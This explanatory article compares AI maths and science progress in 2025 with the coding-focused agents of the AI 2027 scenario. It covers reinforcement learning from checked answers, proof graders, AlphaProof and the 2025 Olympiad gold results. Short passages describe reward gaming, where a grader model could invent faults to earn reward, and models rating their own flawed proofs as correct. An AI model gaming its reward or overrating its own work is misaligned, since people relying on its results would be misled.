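# AI in mathematics and science in 2025, compared with the coding-focused agents of the AI 2027 scenario

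## What AI 2027 predicted about the skills of early AI agents

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop from mid-2025 onward. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. In the story, a leading American company builds AI systems that excel at writing software and uses them to speed up its own research. By the end of 2027, the company has an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario drew more attention than its writers had expected, and people still measure AI progress against it.

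Coding agents improved quickly in the months after AI 2027 was published, but many of the most discussed AI results of 2025 came from other fields. AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for pre-university students. Their scores rose on tests of research-level mathematics, and companies and scientists credited them with discoveries, some of which other experts disputed. Whether these results contradict AI 2027 depends on what it predicted about the skills of early AI systems, and it predicted surprisingly little about mathematics.

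### The authors and their aim

Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier scenario, written in 2021, anticipated American controls on chip exports and models that reason in written steps. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

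Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present, writing what would happen next, and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the more modest aim of making a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least getting critics to argue about specifics.

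In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland said the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, knowing that many individual details were unlikely. The date in the title was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing in early 2024, but his estimate had moved later by publication. In a November 2025 note on the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the team explained that 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any human intellectual work) and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland put his median at the time of publication at around 2031.

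The authors were more confident in the early chapters than in the later ones. Through the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and scores on standard tests. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research in the story, and they thought events could run up to five times faster or slower than they had written. The skills of the early agents therefore fall in the part they considered best grounded.

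### Stumbling assistants and useful coders

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. These agents are better than earlier products such as OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser, but few people use them. They bungle tasks in ways that people joke about online, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month.

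AI 2027 predicted that specialised agents would do better than general assistants, with less publicity. Coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs and make substantial changes to software by themselves, sometimes saving hours or days of work. Research agents would spend half an hour searching the internet to answer a question. AI skills are therefore already uneven in the scenario's first chapter, where the same generation of AI gets shopping orders wrong even as it changes how programmers work.

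In its section on late 2025, AI 2027 introduces OpenBrain, the fictional company at the center of the scenario, which represents whichever real laboratory is ahead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0, was trained with 10^27 arithmetic operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. AI 2027 gives almost no other detail about Agent-0. By early 2026, several competitors have released models that are as good or better, including one with publicly downloadable weights, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1.

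### Agent-1 and the reasons for its peak

In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 internally in late 2025. AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" and gives three reasons in a footnote. OpenBrain deliberately prioritises these skills, it owns a large body of code that is relevant, high-quality training material, and code is easy to give what AI 2027 calls procedural feedback on, since a computer can run a program and check the result without a human judge.

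OpenBrain deliberately focuses on AI research skills because it is racing its American competitors and China, whose leading company in the scenario is DeepCent. Each part of its research that it can hand to AI speeds up the rest, so skill at AI research matters more to the company than any other skill it could train. AI 2027's prediction that Agent-1 would be best at AI research is therefore partly technical and partly about which skills a company in a race would choose to develop.

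AI 2027 measures the benefit of AI agents with a progress multiplier, which compares how fast a company improves its algorithms with and without AI help. In early 2026, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5, so the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that only typed code 1.5 times faster would have a much lower multiplier. It excludes growth in computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. If that half continues at its normal speed, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter. By January 2027, an improved Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it.

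Agent-1's other skills are very uneven. It has more factual knowledge than any human, including PhD-level knowledge of every field. It can use practically every programming language, and it solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly. The training that taught it to write code and browse the web has also made it a good hacker, and its knowledge could substantially help a terrorist who wanted a biological weapon. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he expected the hacking to alarm people first, partly because AIs were already making especially quick progress at coding.

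Yet Agent-1 does badly at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has never played. AI 2027 compares it to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Since most people's workday can be divided into smaller tasks, Agent-1 can still automate a good deal of routine work if the user breaks it up first.

### The forecasts in numbers

Most of the scenario's checkable claims about skills sit in footnotes, as scores on public tests.

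| Point in the scenario | Test | Forecast | The authors' human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | OSWorld (basic tasks on a computer) | 65% | 70% for a typical skilled non-expert |
| Mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real problems in Python software projects) | 85% | None |
| Early 2026, Agent-1 | OSWorld | 80% | A skilled non-expert |
| Early 2026, Agent-1 | Cybench (hacking tasks) | 85% | A top professional team, on tasks that take such teams four hours |
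| Early 2026, Agent-1 | RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning engineering, where 1 equals human experts) | 1.3 | Top experts with eight hours, on well-defined tasks |

Operator scored 38% on OSWorld when AI 2027 was written. The list of predicted skills gives no number for the agents' weakness at long tasks, so that prediction is harder to check than the predicted strengths. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team reviewed its predictions and judged that reality was moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

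These tests cover computer use, software repair, hacking and machine-learning engineering. All of them relate to the plot, in which agents enter the workplace, governments worry about cyberattacks, and AI takes over AI research. None covers mathematics, physics, chemistry or biology.

### What the scenario contains on mathematics and science

AI 2027's most informative passage on mathematics is in an appendix about a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. In amplification, developers spend far more computing power than usual on a problem, by letting the model reason for longer or running many copies at once, and keep only the best answers. In distillation, they train a new model to reach the same answers with much less computing power. The new model is a little better than the old one, and the developers repeat the cycle.

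The method needs some way to tell good answers from bad. AI 2027 says that early versions had worked for years on easily verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems with a clear answer. Mathematics, like coding, was therefore a skill that AI companies already knew how to improve. In the scenario's early 2027, models become good enough at judging more subjective work that OpenBrain can use the method on many other tasks.

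Elsewhere, AI 2027 mentions mathematics only in passing. It uses working through a maths problem to explain why a model would benefit from a better memory, and it mentions that language models are much worse at arithmetic than calculators. A footnote to the darker of its two endings lists "lots of coding and math problems" among the things a later model, Agent-4, did in training. Neither the story nor its appendices include a score on a mathematics test or a forecast for the Olympiad.

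Natural science gets a little more attention, mostly late in the story. Early on, the scenario mentions AI's scientific knowledge (the PhD-level facts, the bioweapon risk) but hardly any discoveries. A footnote to January 2027 cites Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, as a sign that AI already had some basic "research taste", the scenario's term for deciding what to study and which experiments to run. Scientific results become numerous only after AI surpasses human AI researchers. New medicines arrive weekly in 2028, and by 2029 there are cures for most diseases and, in one ending, fusion power. Agent-5, the AI that makes these advances possible in the darker ending, had no explicit training outside AI research and teaches itself other fields when it needs them.

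### Why the team forecast coding first

In an interview with AXRP, Lifland explained why AI 2027 put coding first. The team wanted to know when AI might become superhuman at everything. It first asked when AI would automate coding, which it treated as the main step toward automating AI research, and then how long the rest would take once AI was improving AI. The team thought full automation of coding could arrive in 2026 or early 2027, and that general superhuman ability might follow within months or a year. On that view, most other skills don't need their own forecasts, because AI would gain them once it was improving itself.

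The AI Futures Project's background paper on dates, *Timelines Forecast*, also focuses on coding. It forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from RE-Bench and estimates the time needed to get from a near-perfect score there to real engineering work. The other extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that time horizons on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *Timelines Forecast* calculates that if the doubling time kept getting shorter, an AI in March 2027 could succeed 80% of the time at software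 tasks that take a skilled person years.

Lifland also said the team thought the AI of 2024 lacked long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress through many steps. This includes noticing and correcting one's own mistakes, breaking a problem into parts, and dropping an approach that is not working. Kokotajlo's intuition was that models were already very good at everything else. Companies had not yet done much training for this ability, and he thought that scaling it up by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. Agent-1's trouble with unfamiliar video games is a small example of the same weakness.

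Lifland expects such skills to carry over between tasks, since better planning and error correction help with almost any task. For the same reason, he thinks time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate skills, but a system that can manage a hundred-year project needs few new ones to manage a five-hundred-year project. He admitted that this was an intuition without much data behind it. The original model put 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth, 45% on exponential growth and 10% on slower growth.

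### How to read the silence on mathematics

AI 2027 gives no score for mathematics, but little in the text suggests a low forecast for the subject. The scenario lists mathematics among the subjects on which self-improvement already worked, and Kokotajlo's view that models lacked only long-horizon agency would, if anything, suggest optimism about problems that a person can finish in an afternoon. The score is probably missing partly because the scenario covers only some fields. It has no forecasts for law or translation either.

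The interview better supports a different reading, that the team thought mathematics mattered less to the outcome than AI research did. Lifland did not say this directly about mathematics, but he did say explicitly that the team concentrated on coding because of what automated AI research would set off. An AI with a gold medal in mathematics would not obviously set off anything comparable.

If AI 2027 made no forecast about mathematics, no mathematics result from 2025 can have beaten or missed one. Such results can still be relevant to the claim that help with AI research would be the skill that stood out. Two of the reasons in the footnote about Agent-1, the company's deliberate focus and its own store of code, favour coding and AI research in particular. Another, easy automatic feedback, also applies to many mathematics problems, because a computer can check their answers as readily as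 it can run a program.

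## Why the same training improves mathematics and coding

AI 2027 gave easy automatic feedback as one reason for Agent-1's skill at coding. Companies use the same kind of feedback to train reasoning models, which are language models that learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of mathematics is as quick to check as code, so a company that can train one skill this way can usually train the other.

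### Learning from checked answers

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a model that had only learned to predict text from web pages and books. They had it write 16 answers to each question, which differed because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A program then scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if wrong, and gave a further reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

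The training algorithm compares the 16 answers by subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and every wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the answers with positive values and less likely to produce the others. The team ran 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions.

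Nobody showed the model how to solve the problems. During training, its score on the AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also got longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, presumably because attempts that did this were more often correct.

If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia trained a model for the 2026 Olympiad. For part of the training, the researchers kept only problems that the model could already solve in one to three of four attempts.

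Final-answer problems, which a computer can grade by comparing one number or expression with the known answer, suit this method very well, as does code that comes with test cases. Guo and colleagues used 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems and 8,000 real software bugs, along with logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. Where a programming site kept its test cases private, the team had a model write new ones, discarded any that gave wrong results on correct programs, and kept those that exposed faulty programs.

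In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Wei also points out that people can do some of the checking work in advance. An answer key makes a hard contest problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it.

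Much professional programming takes longer to check than contest problems do. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and they reported no large improvement there over DeepSeek's earlier model. Contest mathematics is closer to contest programming in ease of checking than either is to Agent-1's work at OpenBrain.

### Does practice at one help the other?

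Mathematics and coding could improve together simply because companies train on both, but practice at mathematics also seems to help with code. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 contest mathematics problems that included almost no programming. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%.

This is weaker evidence of a special link between the two skills than it appears, because coding also improved when the team trained the same model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. Those responses were scored by a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer. The chat-trained model's HumanEval score rose to 82.3%, and it did almost as well on a standard mathematics test as the model trained on mathematics. Most of the gains on checkable tasks appeared after only 1,000 training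 questions. One explanation is that a little reinforcement learning, on almost any subject, brings out reasoning ability that the model has already learned from text. The mathematics-trained model still did better on the hardest contest problems, scoring 14.3% on the AIME against 11.7% for the chat-trained model. Leading companies train far larger models for much longer, so it is hard to know how much of the transfer would remain at that scale.

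### Three ways to reward a proof

Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), by another DeepSeek team, explained why rewarding final answers does not solve the problem. A model can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky mistakes, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Models trained this way also judged proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious flaws.

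This was a serious handicap at the Olympiad, where a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point out of seven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted the weakness just before the 2025 contest. The best general-purpose language models could then solve only two of the six problems on that year's American olympiad, which has the same format.

One solution is to train a model to grade proofs. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score a sample of AI-written proofs against a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. They then trained the grader by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

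A grader could exploit this reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while inventing faults. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied its rating into the grader's reward. The average quality of the grader's reports, as judged by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. With the grader in place of the answer key, a proof-writing model could train in much the same way as DeepSeek-R1. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a system that learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's grades. This took more computation than matching answers and carried a greater risk that quirks of the grader would distort the reward. The system's developers screened out garbled and repetitive answers before grading.

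Another solution is to reward a model for criticising its own work. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found mistakes. They made a self-assessment part of every answer and used this reward:

total reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

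The self-assessment scores well only if the model's grade for its own proof matches the grader's and the faults it lists are real. A correct proof that the model grades as correct gets the full score of 1. A worthless proof gets 0 if the model grades it as perfect, and 0.24 if the model grades it as a failure and describes the faults accurately. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing its mistakes before finishing.

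It is unclear how much the reward for self-assessment matters. Moshkov and colleagues adopted most of the design without it, and their system still reached the gold-medal threshold in 2026, with separate graders checking its proofs.

A grader must also improve as the proofs do. Shao and colleagues automated this by running the grader many times on each new proof, checking the faults it reported, and using the results as training data. Human experts labelled none of the data in the last two rounds, though the automatic labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks. The procedure labels a proof as correct if no run finds a genuine fault, so a proof with a mistake that the grader always misses can enter the training data labelled as correct.

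Formal proof avoids the need for a fallible grader. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it, a small trusted program verifies every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built on this idea. Given what remains to be proved, a neural network suggests next steps and estimates how much work is left. A search program tries the promising steps in Lean and explores the branches that look shortest. The system loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs, and the network learns from every statement the system proves or disproves.

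People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so the team had a language model translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. In a contest, however, a proof of a badly translated problem might not solve the original, since Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement. Experts therefore translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved, and a separate system handled geometry.

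Later formal systems are much stronger. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

### More computation at answering time

Hard proofs depend only partly on training. After training, a company can also use more computation on each question by letting the model reason for longer, running many attempts in parallel and choosing among the results. Software that organises this work around a model is called a scaffold.

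Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a perfect checker looks at every attempt. The chance that 32 independent attempts all fail is 0.9 to the 32nd power, or about 3%. The model and checker together therefore succeed about 97% of the time, with no improvement in the model.

Now suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the 32 attempts, about 3.2 are right and 28.8 are wrong, so the checker accepts about 2.9 of each. An accepted answer is right only half the time. Making 1,000 attempts would not help, because about half of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

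Checking each answer several times helps, as long as the checker's mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens if the system accepts only answers that pass every check.

| Checks that must all approve | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 16 | 19% | Almost none | Almost all |

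Strict checking rejects many right answers. With 16 checks, the chance of accepting at least one right answer among 32 attempts falls to about 45%, but it rises back above 99% with 384 attempts.

Those figures match the system Moshkov and colleagues used, which started each 2026 Olympiad problem with 384 attempts and accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the model received up to 16 of the best proofs with the graders' criticisms and wrote 192 revisions, for up to eight rounds. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a similar search with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each.

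Real attempts and checks are not independent, however. Moshkov and colleagues found that doubling the number of attempts from one version of their model added little, while a second version solved problems that the first could not. The graders also repeated the same mistakes. They gave the system about 32 points instead of the official 30 because they overrated its proofs on Problems 3 and 6, which had earned one point each. A separate panel of models run afterwards made the same error.

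Repeated checks can lose their benefit when they all miss the same errors. In the example above, suppose the checker always accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and always rejects the rest. After one check, an accepted answer still has a 50% chance of being right. After sixteen checks, the chance falls to about 17%, because the checks reject most of the right answers but none of the wrong ones whose errors the checker can't detect.

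Lean has no such problem, so extra computation improves results more dependably. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips. It solved 58% when given the equivalent of 500 days on one chip for each problem, during which it trained on easier or related versions. When problems have final answers, a model can also make several attempts and choose the most common answer. With 16 attempts, this raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's model from 77.9% to 86.7%. The method doesn't work for proofs, since two correct proofs may have little wording in common.

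### Are olympiad proofs hard to verify?

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the Olympiad problems. Its researchers said that new techniques had made their models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. If they were right, the result was a sign that this kind of training could work well beyond mathematics and code, but Olympiad proofs may be easy to verify, in which case it was another success on the kind of task that already suited the method.

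Alexander Wei, who led the work, described the team's approach in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. He said earlier reinforcement learning had concentrated on tasks with verifiable rewards, and the first sign of success was progress on tasks without them. The team avoided Lean because informal reasoning can handle far more of the world's problems than formal proof can. His colleague Noam Brown described the techniques as general and said the company had used them, or planned to, in other systems. Neither explained in detail how the techniques worked.

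Sceptics replied in online discussions that olympiad proofs are a poor example of a hard-to-verify task. They wanted to see results in a field where checking is difficult, or a technical argument that the method would carry over. The grading described in the interview partly supports them. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs and agreed on every one, whereas graders would rarely agree so fully about a business plan or a novel.

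Both sides had a point, because "hard to verify" can mean two things. Proofs were hard to verify for the training methods of early 2025, because no simple program can mark a proof written in ordinary prose. But competent mathematicians can settle whether a proof is right, usually in hours, so a model has an objective standard to learn. DeepSeekMath-V2 later showed that a grader could learn that standard well enough to train a strong proof writer, which favours the sceptics' view of proofs. The graders' mistakes at the 2026 Olympiad show that grading is not trivial, at least on the hardest problems.

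There is less evidence on whether the gains spread to open-ended tasks. Yin and colleagues tested their models on ordinary requests with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model picks the better of two responses. The model trained on checkable mathematics won 29.9% of comparisons, up from 4.3% before training, and the one trained on chat requests with a reward model won 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better than the mathematics model. These results suggest that training on checkable tasks helps with open-ended ones only up to a point, and that further gains need a reward suited to the open-ended task.

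The experiment used small models and did not include proof graders or OpenAI's undisclosed techniques, so it cannot settle what OpenAI achieved. A year after the announcement, *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) still placed mathematics and code among the tasks with reliable checks, and called open-ended work harder because a response can succeed in some ways and fail in others. OpenAI's medal is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without an answer key, but much weaker evidence that it can work on tasks where experts disagree.

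### What this predicts for other fields

If the quality of the check largely determines how fast AI improves, fields with fast, cheap checks should advance together, ahead of fields that depend on laboratories or long waits. Jason Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. He gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

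AI should therefore improve at about the same time at mathematics problems with known answers, formal proofs and programming contests. Software engineering should follow a little later, because its tests are slower, and catch up as companies build better ways to run them. In science, AI should improve faster at exam questions than at laboratory discovery. Answers to exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology are as easy to check as answers to mathematics questions, and DeepSeek-R1 trained on 22,000 such questions. A high score on a science exam would therefore be weak evidence that an AI can make discoveries in a laboratory.

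Long tasks should also be slower to train on than short ones, even in a field with perfect checks. Brown pointed out in the Sequoia Capital interview that if a model needs a month to think about a problem, testing it takes a month. The difference in training speed fits the scenario's description of Agent-1, which codes brilliantly but gets lost on long tasks.

Progress within mathematics should be uneven for the same reason. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, the host Dwarkesh Patel argued that it may take a century to see the value of a new concept. His example was group theory, the study of symmetry, which grew out of Évariste Galois's work on equations and later became important in physics and cryptography. Sanderson added that the academy of Galois's day rejected his papers. A reward based on the academy's judgment would have discouraged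 a very useful idea. AI should therefore get better at proving stated theorems sooner than at choosing which concepts are worth inventing.

These predictions would fail if laboratory sciences kept pace with mathematics, for instance because models learned to reason about experiments from their reading. They would also fail if mathematics and coding improved at different rates, even though work in both can be checked in similar ways. That would point to the other influence in AI 2027's explanation of Agent-1, a company's choice of which skills to train hardest.

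## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025 was the first famous test of these training methods after AI 2027 was published. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Some people saw this as a leap in ability, while others thought it showed little that was new. They disagreed mostly because of which six problems were in the contest.

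### The contest and its medals

The IMO has taken place almost every year since 1959. Each country sends up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

Each problem is worth seven points, nearly all of them for the proof. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025), who coaches the American team, describes working as a coordinator, one of the mathematicians who grade for the host. Coordinators solve the problem themselves, then write a marking scheme that gives points for particular steps. After the exam, each country's leader argues for its students' marks, and the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. Several times in 2025, Chen had to ask the head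 of the grading team to come and assure a leader that the scheme really was that strict.

About half the contestants win a medal. In 2025, 630 students from 110 countries competed on Australia's Sunshine Coast. The thresholds were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). Gold usually goes to about the top 8%, and four complete solutions were enough in three of the ten previous contests, as Epoch AI noted beforehand. In 2025 gold took five, but the IMO's *Results* lists 72 gold medals, about 11% of contestants.

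Most of those medallists had the same score as the AI models. Chen counted 45 students tied on 35 points. Three of the six British contestants reached that score with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and none on Problem 6, as did both AI models. Five students scored the full 42, according to The Sun's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* (2025).

### Two models with 35 points

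OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, just after the award ceremony. An unreleased reasoning model had worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary prose. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the researchers' statements. Noam Brown wrote that they had not built the model for the Olympiad and that it thought for hours, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had thought for seconds.

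Google DeepMind followed two days later. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that explores several approaches at once and combines them before it answers. It also worked in prose and within the time limit. Google had prepared it more specifically for the contest, with extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Thang Luong nevertheless told Axios, for *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), that the model was very close to the Gemini model already on sale.

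| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold threshold that year | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | Four | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Form of the proofs | Formal languages such as Lean | Ordinary prose | Ordinary prose |
| Time | Two to three days | Within the contest's time limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Special help | Experts translated the problems | Collection of solutions, general hints | None reported |

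Google DeepMind's main advance in 2025 was that a general-purpose language model read the problems as students do and finished in the time students are given. This mattered more than the seven points it gained over the company's 2024 score, which was already within a point of gold. The 2024 score came from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which took two or three days.

Systems that write formal proofs were also improving. Harmonic, a start-up, posted formal proofs of five of the six problems, and ByteDance's system solved four. But the mathematician Emily Riehl noted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that these systems needed specially written problem statements and days of work.

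### Marks and conditions

The marks appear reliable. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI did not enter officially. It had declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean and, according to Willison, Brown said nobody had invited it to a natural-language version. Three former IMO medallists independently graded OpenAI's proofs.

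One grader thought that calling the AI results "official" was an overstatement. The grader's online post, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, are based on a confidential marking scheme and discussions among several graders. The post does not name the companies, but OpenAI and Google both published their proofs. A commenter on the post who went through three from each company expected all six to earn full marks.

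The conditions are harder to check. Dolinar said the IMO could not verify how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Riehl objected that a model may write many solutions and submit the one it rates highest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best paper. Terence Tao, a mathematician who won IMO gold as a boy, added that a team that did badly could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

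These objections matter a lot when comparing AI with students, but less when judging what AI can do, because a company can run as many copies of a model as it is willing to pay for. Tao's point about silent withdrawals applies to both, because the public may have heard only from the companies that did well.

### What public models managed

MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave the 2025 problems to models that were already public, including OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model submitted four answers per problem, and chose each answer from 32 attempts by judging a knockout tournament between them. Gary Marcus notes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that none of the models earned enough points for a bronze medal.

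Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It solved Problem 3 and got substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). MathArena thought the gaps in those two solutions were fairly minor logical faults. Riehl wrote that no public model produced a completely correct solution, but Chen, like Epoch AI, reports that one solved Problem 3.

Within days, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported that the same public model could solve five of the six problems with a scaffold around it and no further training. Their instructions helped the model by suggesting induction for Problem 1, where it is central to the short solution, and coordinates for Problem 2. Allowing for that help, much of the ability behind the gold-level scores seems to have been present already in a model anyone could use.

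### The easiest problem and the hardest

Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no public model solved it in MathArena's test. The problem concerns a triangle of dots with n dots along each side. For n = 4, the rows contain 4, 3, 2 and 1 dots. A set of n straight lines together passes through every dot, and a line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants had to find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however large the triangle.

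*IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives a short proof. With n = 4 there are 10 dots, 9 of them on the outer edge of the triangle. A line that does not run along a side passes through at most two edge dots, so four such lines cover at most 8 of the 9. At least one of the four lines must therefore run along a side. Removing that line and its four dots leaves a smaller triangle with three dots to a side, covered by the other three lines. A line along a side is not sunny, so the number of sunny lines does not change.

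The argument works for every larger triangle. The edge has 3(n − 1) dots, and n lines can cover at most 2n of them unless one line runs along a side. Since 2n is too small whenever n is more than 3, any larger triangle can be reduced step by step to one with six dots and three lines, which a contestant can check by hand.

Both experimental models proved the shrinking step. Epoch AI found that they used paragraphs of algebra where Chen's solution uses a sentence, and suggested that language models lack the spatial intuition to see that a triangle without one side is a smaller triangle of the same shape. On this view, the experimental models succeeded because they had enough time to work around the geometry. But the reader who checked the proofs under the coordinator's post thought OpenAI's was very human, and Google's less intuitive but neater.

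In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. The obvious plan, which leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered, uses 4,048 tiles because each row needs two strips, one on each side of the uncovered square, except the first and last rows, which need only one.

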